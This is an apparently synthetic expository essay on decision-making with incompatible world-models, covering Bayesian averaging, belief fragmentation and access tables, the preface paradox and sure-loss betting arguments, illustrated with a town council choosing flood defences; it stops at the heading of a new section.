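# How an agent can act on several incompatible world-models and reconcile them

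## World-models, incompatibility and the single-model ideal

The problem of acting on incompatible world-models belongs to decision theory, the theory of knowledge and artificial intelligence research. It arises when an agent (a person, an organisation or a machine that chooses among actions) holds two or more models of the world that cannot all be true, cannot yet merge them, and has to act anyway. A scientist may have to work with two theories of the same phenomenon that contradict each other. Someone may trust both their own reading of a situation and that of a friend who disagrees. Much of the work on the problem starts from the ideal of combining the rival models into one, with each weighted by its probability. This ideal is easy to write down, and there is a good case for following it where an agent can, but it makes demands that real agents often cannot meet.

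### Basic terms

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the physical world in their minds and use them to try out actions before taking them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the term "world model" back to Craik and finds no consensus among AI researchers on what such a model is or what it should predict. It defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world passes from state to state, under the limits of finite computing resources. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) defines it more plainly as a model that predicts the next state from a current state and an action. Economists often mean something simpler. In *Decision-making under model misspecification* (2026), a study of climate policy by Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues, a model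 is a probability distribution over the states of the world that a decision-maker does not control. For an agent that has to choose, a world-model in any of these senses is a representation that assigns probabilities to events and to the results of actions.

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in rain, for instance, is 80% confident that it will rain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, two norms for credences form the core of the Bayesian view. The first is that an agent's credences should follow the rules of probability, so its credences in rain and in no rain, for example, should sum to 1. The second is that the agent should respond to new evidence by conditionalization, which means reducing its credence in every possibility the evidence excludes to zero and scaling up the rest in proportion.

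Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an act, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU(act) = P(event 1) × u(outcome 1) + P(event 2) × u(outcome 2) + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes the rule "choose the act with the highest expected utility" as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, though it has serious rivals. An act is what the agent does in one situation, and a policy is a rule that specifies what to do in each situation.

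A worldview is broader than a world-model because it also includes the values and advice that come with the model. In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, Richard Ngo (2022) uses the term for ideologies, scientific paradigms, moral theories, sets of heuristics and the perspectives of individual people, provided one can work out what each implies without reference to the others. A worldview's advice can be better than its forecasts, since a set of principles may guide a person well while yielding almost no predictions about which good outcomes will follow.

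### Three kinds of conflict

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as the condition in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right conceptual model of a system, the probabilities of its key variables, or how to value the outcomes. The same three categories apply to a single agent that holds several models.

The mildest conflict is between models that describe the same events but assign them different probabilities. The probabilities lie on one scale, so an agent can at least compare them, and can average them.

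Models can also differ in their variables. One model of a river might track snowmelt and rainfall upstream, while another tracks the silt that slowly raises the riverbed. The event "the bed rises ten centimetres" has a probability in the silt model but none in the snowmelt model, which has no variable for the bed's height. The two models need not contradict each other, but they can't be compared event by event because they don't cover the same events.

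People can agree completely about the facts and still disagree about values. Two councillors who accept the same flood forecast may want to spend the town's money differently, one to keep an old neighbourhood together and the other to keep its residents dry. Clashing worldviews usually differ in more than one of these ways at once, and a method that handles differences in probability may not help with the others.

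### A town with two models of its river

In a small example, a town lies on a river that either stays low or runs high each year. Its council has two models. Model A gives a low river an illustrative probability of 0.9, and model B gives it 0.1. The council can raise the levee, the bank that keeps the water out, which serves the town well if the river stays low but fails if it runs high. It can move the low quarter, the district nearest the water, which helps in a high year but causes pointless disruption in a low one. Or it can do half of each, which gives a tolerable result either way. Everyone on the council accepts the same payoffs, so the models conflict only over probabilities.

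| Act | Payoff if low | Payoff if high | Expected utility under A | Expected utility under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the levee | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Move the low quarter | 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Do half of each | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Under A, for instance, raising the levee is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. A council that used only A would raise the levee and one that used only B would move the quarter, but either council would rank doing half of each second.

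### The Bayesian ideal

The Bayesian answer is to treat "which model is right?" as one more uncertain question. The council puts a weight p on model A, meaning its probability that A is the true model, and leaves 1 − p for B. It then averages the expected utilities with those weights:

- Raise the levee: 9p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 8p
- Move the low quarter: 1p + 9(1 − p) = 9 − 8p
- Do half of each: 6

The levee has the highest average when p is above 0.625, and moving the quarter has the highest when p is below 0.375. Between those values, doing half of each has the highest average, even though it is not the best option under either model alone. At p = 0.5, for example, the levee and the move each average 5, while half of each averages 6.

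*Classical Subjective Expected Utility* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2012) derives this two-stage average from assumptions about choice. It assumes that a decision-maker knows the true model is on a given list and satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility. It also assumes that she never prefers a bet on event B to a bet on event A if every listed model makes A at least as probable as B. Under these assumptions, she behaves as if she had a prior probability for each model and averaged expected utilities across the models. Averaging the models' probabilities first, to get a single "predictive" probability for each event, leads to the same choice. For the town, the predictive probability of a low river is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which is 0.5 when p is 0.5.

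The blended number hides something, though. A council with a single model that puts the chance of a low river at 0.5 makes the same choice this year as a council split evenly between A and B. They part company as soon as the river does anything. If the single model treats each year as a separate coin toss, a low year teaches the first council nothing. The second council applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to what happened and rescales the results to sum to 1:

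new p = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

One low year raises p from 0.5 to 0.9. The blended probability of a low river next year rises from 0.5 to 0.82, the levee is now worth 8.2, and the council abandons its compromise. One high year would have lowered p to 0.1 and moved the council in the opposite direction. Each low year multiplies the odds on A by nine, and each high year divides them by nine. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that for models like these two, in which the years are independent and the probabilities differ, the decision-maker ends up acting as if she knew the true model, provided that the true model is on the list.

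One reason for the council to merge its models, rather than let each department use its own, is that departments with different models can make bets that together are certain to lose money. Suppose the levee office works from A and the housing office from B. The levee office should be willing to pay $90 for a bet that returns $100 if the river stays low, and the housing office should be willing to pay $90 for a bet that returns $100 if it runs high. A bookmaker who sells both bets collects $180 and pays out $100, so the town loses $80 whether the river is high or low. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch Book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out known weak points in the argument. People may have credences that they would refuse to bet on, and the threat of losing money is a practical reason to be coherent, whereas one might want a reason based on truth. The town's loss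 also depends on both offices betting from the same budget on the same event.

### Why the ideal can be out of reach

Ngo accepts the ideal of a single coherent worldview and lists what usually stands in the way: too little time, too little information, and limits on what a mind can do. The last is more serious than it sounds. Averaging two numbers is easy, but a full model needs a probability for every combination of its variables, and thirty yes-or-no variables already have more than a billion combinations. To update, the agent must also know what probability each of its models gives to what it has just observed. Bayesian norms assume this knowledge because they require a credence of 1 in every logical truth, a condition called logical omniscience. An ideal Bayesian therefore never has to work out what its own theories imply, but Einstein had to. In 1915 he found by calculation that general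 relativity entailed an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident in the theory without gathering new data, and conditionalization on new evidence leaves no obvious room for that change.

Bayesians reply that a standard can be worth striving for even if nobody reaches it, and that theorists can remove the idealizations one at a time. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) doubt that better approximations will be enough. Their survey, *Embedded Agency*, describes what goes wrong when a theory of rational action has to cover agents that are part of the world they act on. Such an agent is smaller than its world and cannot hold an exact description of everything, because the description would have to include the agent, and the description inside the agent, and so on.

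Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, formalize the size limit. They represent an agent as an automaton running inside a larger computing environment, and prove that the automaton's capacity cannot exceed its own finite internal state. Some sequences of inputs and outputs are therefore beyond its capacity, however large it grows. This shows that the agent's models must leave things out, but not that the agent needs several models. The argument for several models is that an agent without the resources to use its most detailed model everywhere will use a rough one for most purposes and switch to the detailed one when it must. Demski and Garrabrant point out that models at different levels of detail do not match perfectly and may seriously contradict each other, and that standard probability theory offers little help with moving between them.

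Without common variables, the agent then can't do the calculation. If the council learns that the riverbed has risen, Bayes' rule requires the probability of this under each model, and the snowmelt model doesn't assign one. Someone could extend the snowmelt model to cover silt, but the extension would be their own invention, and with large worldviews the result may be what Ngo calls a "frankenstein worldview", full of internal inconsistencies. Values raise the same problem, because the things an agent cares about may not be variables in its more accurate model, just as a description of the town in terms of water molecules has no variable for the low quarter.

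Even world-models that share variables may have no common unit of value. An agent's preferences fix its utility function only up to a positive affine transformation: multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves every choice the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to Celsius and Fahrenheit, two scales for one temperature. The choice of scale is harmless within a single worldview, but it can change the result when an agent averages across two. Suppose A and B come from worldviews with different values, and someone writes B's payoffs on a scale ten times larger. The expected utilities under B become 10, 90 and 60, which keeps B's order of preference but changes the average. At p = 0.5, moving the quarter now scores 45.5, against 33 for half of each and 9.5 for the levee, and the levee comes out on top only if p exceeds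 about 0.94, even though the river and everyone's preferences are the same as before. This problem does not arise when the worldviews share their values, as the council's models do. Otherwise the agent has to choose how to convert one scale into the other, and the preferences do not determine that choice.

The remaining obstacle is that the true model may not be among the agent's candidates. In statistics, realizability is the assumption that it is. Game theorists say that an agent's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives at least some weight to the true model. Convergence results for Bayesian mixtures, such as the one in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), require this condition.

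Without realizability, one guarantee still holds. The probability that a mixture assigns to any run of years is at least p times the probability that A assigns to it. If forecasts are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the mixture can therefore fall behind A by at most −log p in total. For a council that starts at p = 0.5, this is one bit over any number of years, and the same limit applies to B. But this only compares the mixture with the models on the list, and both may be poor. Suppose the river is low in half of all years, at random. Each year then shifts the odds by a factor of nine towards one model or the other. After a century, one kind of year typically leads the other by about eight, which puts the odds at roughly 43 million to one in favour of a model that is wrong. The lead will later reverse, and the council will swing between near-certainty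 in A and near-certainty in B for as long as it keeps records. In most years it will choose the levee or the move, each really worth 5, over a compromise worth 6. Demski and Garrabrant list such endless oscillation among the failures that can follow when realizability fails, along with badly calibrated probabilities and mistaken conclusions about causes.

A longer list of models would solve the problem with this particular river, but it helps less when the world contains other agents who are also learning. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe two players who each assume that the other's strategy lies in some class. The strategy that does well against every member of the class may lie outside it. If Alice's strategy is in the class, Bob's successful reply to the class may not be, and then Alice is trying to learn something she has ruled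 out in advance. The council would be in Alice's position if a town upstream opened its sluices according to what it expected the council to build. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a broad, natural class that contains its own best learners. Demski and Garrabrant saw a very general solution in reflective oracles, idealized devices that answer questions about machines like themselves and randomize where a definite answer would produce a paradox, but the agents in that solution need unlimited computing power. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* credits work from 2025 with a solution for one class of Bayesian agents. Kosoy and Pathak still consider the general problem open, and note that learning without realizability is often computationally intractable even where the realizable version is easy.

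Economists call uncertainty about which listed model is right "ambiguity" and doubt about the whole list "misspecification", and they have decision rules for each. Doubt about the whole list also changes what the weight p means. If A and B may both be false, p cannot be the probability that A is true, because the two weights sum to 1 and leave no probability for "neither". Ghirri and colleagues suggest reading such a weight as the agent's belief that a model is the best available approximation to the truth. A council with p = 0.9 would then be confident that A fits the river better than B does, but it might still think A is a poor predictor of how often the river will run high.

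## Keeping several belief systems in one agent

An agent that cannot merge two world-models can keep both and use each in a different kind of situation. Philosophers call this fragmentation. Each fragment is an internally coherent set of beliefs. Fragments may contradict one another, but any one action draws on only one of them. Philosophers first proposed fragmentation to describe how people already think, and only later worked out how a person with several belief systems ought to choose.

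### Two street plans and a chess player

The usual example is David Lewis's account of his own beliefs about Princeton, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines how a person with these beliefs would behave. Asked where north is, he points across the road when he is on Nassau Street and along the track when he is on the train. To get from one to the other, he always sets off at right angles to the one he is leaving.

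Egan argues that the man has two consistent pictures of Princeton rather than one inconsistent picture, because he acts sensibly on one plan in the street and on another on the train. It's hard to say what acting on a single, impossible plan would involve, and he doesn't wander at random. In the first plan the street and the railroad both run east–west, and in the second both run north–south. The belief that they are parallel belongs to both plans, so it guides him everywhere. Frank Ramsey described belief as a map by which we steer. Egan borrows Seth Yalcin's revision, in which a person has an atlas and steers by different pages at different times.

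Robert Stalnaker used fragments for a different reason, to explain why people don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs. In *Inquiry* (1984) he identified the content of a belief with the set of possible worlds (complete ways things might be) in which it is true. A proof's conclusion is true in every world where its premises are all true, so on this account anyone who believes the premises already believes the conclusion, however long the proof. To explain why people often don't, Stalnaker proposed that someone can be in two stable belief states at once, each of which shows itself in different situations. If one premise belongs to the first state and another to the second, the person may never combine them.

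Two fragments can guide behaviour at the same time. Egan adapts Stalnaker's example of a shrewd but inarticulate chess player, who plays an expert game while sincerely giving his classmates terrible advice about theirs. A theorist describing him has to state which kinds of behaviour each fragment guides, as well as when and where.

### The access table

*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) builds a decision theory on these ideas. It begins with two people trying to complete a crossword entry, a six-letter English word that ends in MT. One fills in DREA at once, while the other leaves the squares blank. Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but they differ in the conditions under which they can use that knowledge. A list of what each person knows would therefore not explain why only one of them completes the entry.

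An access table records those conditions. Each row pairs a kind of choice situation, which Elga and Rayo call a choice condition, with a full credence function. For the struggling solver, the first row covers working on the puzzle when the word "dreamt" has already come up. His credence that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling is then high, and he fills in the squares. The second row covers working on the same puzzle when the word has not come to mind, and here the credence is low. Further rows cover other uses of the same knowledge, such as writing an essay or answering a direct question. With illustrative numbers, the table looks like this:

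| Choice condition | Credence that "dreamt" is a word with that spelling | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Working on the puzzle, "dreamt" in mind | 0.99 | Writes DREA |
| Working on the puzzle, "dreamt" not in mind | 0.05 | Leaves the squares blank |
| Writing an essay that needs the word | 0.99 | Spells it correctly |
| Answering "Is 'dreamt' a word that ends in MT?" | 0.99 | Says yes |

The successful solver's table has a high number in the second row too.

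In Elga and Rayo's account, the struggling solver believes that "dreamt" is a word despite the 0.05, because belief depends on the whole table. If high credence in one row were enough for belief, he would believe both that "dreamt" is a word and that it isn't, since the second row gives the denial 0.95. If belief required high credence in every row, he would not believe that it is a word, which is also wrong. They propose instead to credit a person with whatever beliefs would predict roughly the same behaviour as the table.

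Their fragmented choice rule says that an agent in condition c should maximise expected utility by P_c, the credences in row c. Suppose a correct entry is worth 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0. Writing DREA then has an expected utility of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 by the first row and 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9 by the second, so the solver follows the rule both when he writes DREA in the first condition and when he leaves the squares blank in the second. For an agent whose table has only one row, the rule is the same as ordinary expected utility maximisation.

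The town council from the first section could work the same way, using model A in meetings about the levee and model B in meetings about housing. Its works committee would raise the levee, and its housing committee would move the low quarter. Because each committee uses only one model, neither would choose the compromise of doing half of each, as the council would if it averaged the two models with equal weight.

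The rule also doesn't assess whether the right row is active. Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo*, describes someone who promises to collect the children from school but works through the afternoon instead. The promise doesn't come to mind, and working is the best choice according to the credences that do. He satisfies the rule but still goes wrong, because he ought to have remembered. Similarly, a committee that uses the housing model in a levee meeting can follow the rule perfectly while using the wrong model. An access table records which model an agent uses in each situation, but the agent needs a further standard to judge whether that model suits the situation.

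Elga and Rayo suggest pairing the credence function in each row with a value function, which makes the row something close to a worldview. For agents with imprecise credences, they would also let a row contain a set of such pairs. Egan's complaint applies to values too. Someone who considers only how delicious the cake is, and not their health, may maximise expected utility using the wrong values.

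### Why one credence function is not enough

Elga and Rayo argue that the struggling solver needs more than a single, slightly defective credence function. Their argument starts from a different case. Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson answers a hard logic problem within seconds. Watson learns that the answer is on a note within easy reach. Obviously he may look at it. But a theory that requires logical omniscience represents Watson as already certain of the answer, and an agent who is certain gains nothing from the effort of looking.

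The simplest repair, dropping the requirement and letting Watson have any credences he likes in logically complex sentences, permits too much. If Watson understands the word "and", it would be irrational for him to be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. The theory seems to need a credence function that has to respect only the obvious entailments. A credence function q respects the entailment from sentence A to sentence B when q(A) ≤ q(B).

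No single function can satisfy that description. Take a proof in which each sentence obviously entails the next, from A₁ to Aₙ. If q respects every step, then

q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ),

and so q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ). Someone with credence 0.9 in the first line of a two-hundred-line proof of this kind must have credence of at least 0.9 in the last, even if nobody could see the connection without working through the proof. Long chains of obvious steps are how mathematicians reach conclusions that are not obvious, so respect for the obvious entailments brings respect for many unobvious ones with it.

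With several credence functions, the chain can break. Suppose one row respects the step from A₁ to A₂, with credence 0.9 in each, and another respects the step from A₂ to A₃, with credence 0.3 in each. The two rows disagree about A₂, so the credence in A₃ need not be 0.9 or higher. For Elga and Rayo, logical competence is therefore a property of the whole table. A competent agent respects each obvious step in the rows where the relevant sentences are salient, meaning the agent is attending to them. Gottlob Frege understood his logical system and could follow each simple inference in it, but no row of his table combined the inferences that led to a contradiction until Bertrand Russell's letter of 1902 drew his attention to it.

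To explain how a coherent credence function can miss a logical truth, Elga and Rayo follow Stalnaker and treat the ignorance as ignorance about language. Their possible worlds include some in which people use "and" or "or" to mean something else. A row may leave such worlds open for sentences the agent is not attending to, but must exclude them for salient sentences. People don't always meet even this requirement. A card player who is thinking about the sentences "it's an ace" and "it's a heart" must have credence 4/52 + 13/52 − 1/52 = 16/52 that the card is one or the other, and many competent players would hesitate over that sum. Elga and Rayo present the model as simplified. They also allow that one might escape the argument about chains by keeping a single credence function and restricting how it may change over time.

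### How a train of thought joins fragments

In this theory, thinking something through means carrying information from one row to the others. When an agent attends to new sentences, it enters a new choice condition c, and some logical information O_c becomes obvious. The agent then conditionalizes every row on O_c, replacing the old credences P_d(·) with P_d(· | O_c) for each condition d.

Elga and Rayo illustrate this with a bet that one of Moriarty's associates offers to Watson. It costs £5 and pays £100 if a certain sentence is true. With S for "it is sunny" and W for "it is windy", the sentence is:

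((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

The sentence is a contradiction, though it doesn't look like one at first. Watson first notices that the opening part, "(S and not W) or S", is true exactly when S is, and he updates all his rows to reflect this. Later he notices that "(S and W) or W" is true exactly when W is. The simplified sentence requires S and W to both be true, but also requires that they not both be true. By the end, every row gives the sentence probability 0, and Watson declines the bet.

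Elga and Rayo treat whether Watson stops to think, and which part of the sentence he looks at next, as ordinary choices. Attending to a part of the sentence is an act, and its expected utility depends on the credences Watson has before he does it. Suppose, for illustration, that he starts with a credence of 0.2 in the sentence and values each pound equally. Buying at once is worth 0.2 × £100 − £5 = £15 to him. If he expects a minute's thought to settle whether the sentence is true, he can think first and buy only if it is, which is worth 0.2 × £95 = £19. He should therefore do so if he values the time and effort at less than £4. Once he has started, he does better to attend to a part of the sentence he hasn't examined than to one he has just finished or to a sweet childhood memory, because he expects to learn more from it.

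This invites a regress, because an agent could also deliberate about whether to deliberate. Elga and Rayo acknowledge that at some point an agent must choose an option without deliberating further. They offer the rule as a standard for a theorist to judge Watson's choices from outside, so Watson need not do the calculations himself. This limits the regress but doesn't give the agent a rule for when to stop deliberating.

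Egan thinks the updating is too demanding. To succeed, Watson needs only the row he is using to learn the logic, but the theory makes every other row learn it too. Any theory on which all fragments take in all the evidence faces a more general difficulty. Egan's example is Lucille, who learned the name of the youngest von Trapp child from *The Sound of Music*. She can't recall it, but says "Yes, of course" when someone asks whether it was Gretl. If every fragment had taken in the name, she could answer both questions, and further evidence would gradually make all her fragments alike. Egan concludes that a full model must also specify which evidence each fragment takes in. Elga and Rayo expect a more general version of their theory to leave some rows unchanged.

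For the council, the more basic limit is that this kind of thinking supplies only logical information. Watson's rows converge on Moriarty's sentence because logic settles the question. Models A and B are each consistent, so working out what they entail will not bring 0.9 and 0.1 closer together. To do that, the council needs observations of the river or one of the methods for removing a conflict between models.

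### When it is better to stay divided

Egan argues that even an agent with enough memory and computing power is not always better off with one set of beliefs. Some ways of forming beliefs are unreliable, and an agent may be stuck with them. In a unified mind, a false belief from such a source combines with everything else the agent believes and can misdirect all its behaviour. Keeping the belief in a separate fragment can limit the damage, because the belief then guides only a few actions and the agent does not use it in reasoning outside that fragment. More computing power would not help, because a faster reasoner would only draw more conclusions from the mistake.

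Egan compares two agents in a case where the evidence strongly supports some claim. One has a unified mind and believes that the claim is false. The other is divided, with one fragment that accepts the claim and one that suspends judgement. The divided agent is more responsive to the evidence. In another example, a student becomes convinced in a philosophy seminar that there is no such thing as causation, and afterwards plays billiards. Egan suggests that it may be reasonable for the student to argue from that belief in the seminar but rely on a belief in causation when aiming the cue, since nobody can plan a shot without assuming that one ball moves another.

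Limited attention is another reason for an agent to divide its beliefs into fragments. Someone driving in Baltimore benefits from having their beliefs about Baltimore available and their beliefs about New Brunswick out of the way. Having each fragment active in the other city would be disastrous. Whether fragmentation helps therefore depends on which fragment is active in which situation, and the fragmented choice rule does not evaluate this.

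The argument from quarantine is the strongest of these, but it holds only for an agent that knows a source is bad and cannot correct for it, or that cannot help believing the source's readings when it sees them. Suppose model B relies on a river gauge that sometimes sticks. If only the housing committee uses B, a stuck gauge misleads only that committee. But a council that knew how often the gauge stuck could lower its confidence in the readings and use them everywhere.

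### Norby's objection and the question of rows

A theory with enough fragments can fit any behaviour, and Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that this makes the theory empty. He asks what it adds to say that the beliefs of Lewis's character about the streets are in different fragments. The theorist's law is presumably that a person who believes something will act as if it is true whenever the fragment that contains it is active. But calling a fragment active just means that it guides what the person does, so the law only means that people who are disposed to act on a belief are disposed to act on it. Psychologists could fill in the conditions that make people retrieve particular memories, but then those findings would explain the behaviour, and the theorist could drop the word "fragment".

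Norby also doubts that psychology will discover the fragments. How easily someone retrieves a memory depends on how recently and how often they have retrieved it, and on the cues around them. These factors vary between memories in the same memory system. A picture of an octopus can bring to mind facts about octopuses but not facts about spiders, although the same system stores both. Fragments separated wherever retrieval differs would therefore not match the divisions that psychologists have found.

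Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, argue on psychological grounds that fragments are real stores of information that the mind can open independently, and that people normally revise beliefs in one store at a time. Part of their evidence comes from conditioning. A dog learns in one room to expect food when a bell rings. In a second room, the experimenter rings the bell without giving food until the dog stops salivating. When the dog returns to the first room, it salivates at the bell again without further training, even after as many as 160 unlearning trials. Humans show the same effect. Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain this by proposing that the mind opens a new fragment in the second room and leaves the first one unchanged. They explain in the same way why a person's implicit bias returns soon after experimenters reduce it.

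These experiments are strong evidence against the view that every belief is always available. They don't show that beliefs are kept in separate stores, because a single store would produce the same behaviour if its contents were available only in the right surroundings. Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between the two descriptions, since they define a store partly by how its contents are accessed. That answers the objection that fragments aren't real, but it also makes them much less like compartments than the word "fragment" suggests.

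Another reply is to make no claim about mental machinery. In *Fragmentation and information access* (2019), Elga and Rayo compare an access table with an ordinary credence function, which also leaves open what goes on inside the head. Two creatures with quite different brains could have the same table. They accept that a table with a separate row for every occasion would merely list dispositions. They want the table's conditions to be fine enough to capture as much of the agent's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe it reasonably systematically.

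This reply works to the extent that a coarse table can turn out to be wrong. A two-row table for the council predicts that the housing committee will also use model B for its next decision, whether that is about insurance or drains. If the committee insures its buildings by model A, the table is wrong, and a theorist who fixes it by adding a row for insurance makes the theory less systematic. Lewis's two plans pass this kind of test because they predict where he will point, which way he will walk and what directions he will give. But Elga and Rayo don't say how much accuracy is worth giving up for a more systematic theory, and Egan still lists the choice of constraints as an urgent open question.

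Norby also objects that acting on a claim in some settings isn't enough for believing it. Suppose someone says that the man with the gold tooth stole their hat. The listener knows that the tooth isn't gold but goes along with the description to keep the conversation moving. The listener then acts as if the tooth were gold without believing that it is. Elga and Rayo's comparison of whole patterns of behaviour can handle this case, since the listener would deny that the tooth is gold as soon as anybody asked. Lewis is harder to classify, because he would sincerely assert something on the train that he would deny in the street. An agent can often act without settling whether it believes a model or merely works with it, as the housing committee can when it plans by model B.

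### Too much logic inside each fragment

In *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Tang (2023) argue that dividing beliefs into fragments doesn't solve the problem of how people can fail to see what follows from their own beliefs, because the problem recurs within a single fragment. If a person knows some premises within a fragment, and also knows, as general rules, the few inference rules needed to derive a conclusion from them, then the premises are true and the rules valid in every possible world in that fragment. The first step of the derivation is therefore true in all those worlds, and by the same reasoning so is each later step. The person thus knows the conclusion within that fragment, however complicated it is. Two premises and the rules for two connectives, such as "not" and "if", are enough to yield conclusions far too complicated for anyone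 to see immediately.

A defender could hold that people never have the premises and the rules together in one fragment. Bjerring and Tang reply that such a person might believe that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, yet fail to conclude that Rome has many fountains. A mind this fragmented would lose the modest competence that the theory was meant to protect. The defender could also say that ordinary people know only particular instances of inference rules. But first-year logic students know the general rules and still can't recognize every theorem.

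Elga and Rayo can answer that their theory requires a row to conform to logic only for the sentences that are salient in it, and the remote conclusions aren't salient. Bjerring and Tang challenge this answer with a very small logical step. If someone is attending to S₁, to S₂ and to "S₁ and S₂", it is hard to see why "S₂ and (S₁ and S₂)" would fall outside their attention, since they are already attending to all of its parts. A defender can insist that it does, and attention must end somewhere, but the theory would then need an account of attention, which it doesn't yet have. If the objection succeeds, it weakens fragmentation as an explanation of logical ignorance. It doesn't affect the council's use of the theory, because the council's trouble is that it has two different estimates of the river, each of which could be fully worked out.

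### The preface paradox

A recent dispute concerns whether beliefs that conflict in this way are inconsistent at all. In the preface paradox, Anna, a historian, believes every claim in her book after years of study. She also believes that the book contains at least one false claim, and says so in the preface, because she knows she is fallible. Each belief seems rational, but they cannot all be true. Philosophers usually conclude that rational beliefs can be jointly inconsistent. Lai (2025) argues in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox* that the paradox does not show this, whether or not Anna's mind is unified.

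Lai argues that if Anna's mind is fragmented, the demand that all her beliefs be consistent doesn't apply to her, because it assumes a single belief system. If her mind is unified, she has every claim and its justification in view at once, so she has no good reason to believe the preface, just as someone who wrote a two-sentence book and vividly recalls the evidence for both sentences would have none. Lai considers the reply that there might be contrary evidence Anna has never met, but rejects it because it would lead to general scepticism. By that standard, nobody could rationally believe that there is still furniture in the room they have just left.

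Neither half of the dilemma is secure. Even if Anna is excused from a rule about consistency, her claims, including the preface, still cannot all be true. And a unified mind can have good reason to believe the preface. Suppose the book makes 300 claims, and Anna has credence 0.99 in each and treats their errors as independent. Her credence that all of them are true should then be 0.99^300, or about 0.05. With one coherent credence function, she can therefore be very confident of each claim and about 95% confident that at least one is wrong. Lai's argument concerns outright belief, and the preface gives an agent that acts on credences no reason to divide its mind. The two river models do give it a reason, because no single credence function assigns a low river both 0.9 and 0.1.

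### The sure loss and how to avoid it

The Dutch Book against the levee and housing offices also works against a single council that changes models from day to day. Suppose it uses model A on Monday and model B on Tuesday. On Monday a bookmaker offers to sell it, for 0.8, a bet that pays 1 if the river stays low. Under A the bet is worth 0.9, so buying it looks like a gain of 0.1. On Tuesday he offers to buy an identical bet from the council for 0.2. Under B the bet is worth only 0.1, so selling it also looks like a gain of 0.1.

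| Trades | Result if low | Result if high |
|---|---|---|
| Buy at 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Sell at 0.2 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| Both | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The council has paid 0.8 and received 0.2, and the two bets cancel out, so it loses 0.6 whether or not the river floods. Trades that don't look like gambling can cause the same kind of loss, such as selling flood cover at a low price on Monday and buying it back at a high price on Tuesday.

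Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, examines arguments of this kind, in which a bookmaker who knows no more than the agent can still exploit it. He finds that they all assume the agent makes each decision separately. If the council considers both offers together, it chooses among the rows of the table above, and "neither" beats "both" whatever its credences. A competent agent that prefers more money to less will never choose the certain loss from taking both. Choosing jointly protects the council without reconciling its models, but the council still needs a way to decide among buying, selling and doing neither. Under A it would only buy, and under B it would only sell. With equal weight on each model, either trade has an expected result of −0.3, so the council should do neither.

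Joint decisions are fairly easy when the offers arrive together, but much harder when they come on different days, because the agent has to settle complicated plans in advance and then keep to them. Rabinowicz also argues that foresight alone does not protect an agent, contrary to a popular idea. The council's case supports him. Suppose that on Monday it knows it will think by B on Tuesday and will sell the bet. By Monday's credences, that sale has an expected value of 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. If the council also buys today, it expects to gain 0.1 on the purchase, for a total of −0.6. So it buys, knowing that it is certain to lose, because refusing would leave it with an expected −0.7. It cannot control what it will do on Tuesday. If it could bind itself not to sell, its expected total by Monday's credences would rise from −0.6 to +0.1, so it should be willing to pay up to 0.7 for the restraint.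 McClennen uses the term "resolute choice" for the ability to make a plan and carry it out without such outside force.

Rabinowicz therefore reads the sure-loss argument as conditional advice: an agent that will make its decisions separately had better have coherent credences. The advice has most force for decisions spread over time, which are the hardest to make jointly. Isaac Levi took almost the opposite view. He accepted sure-loss arguments about simultaneous offers but rejected those about offers made over time, and he later seemed to reject both kinds. Rabinowicz better explains the council's loss, since the two-day version exploits the gap between what the council wants on Monday and what it will do on Tuesday. He concedes a weakness in the usual argument, which treats credences as betting prices even for agents who violate the theory that links the two. That worry is smaller here,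 because each of the council's rows is coherent and each trade maximises expected utility by the row in use.

The loss gives the council a reason to settle on one price for bets on the river, or at least to have the two committees check their trades against each other, but it is not evidence about the river. A council that used model A for everything would be safe from this bookmaker. But if B were right, it would lose an average of 0.7 on every bet it bought at 0.8, more than the 0.6 it loses by contradicting itself.

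## Storing what another agent believes without adopting it

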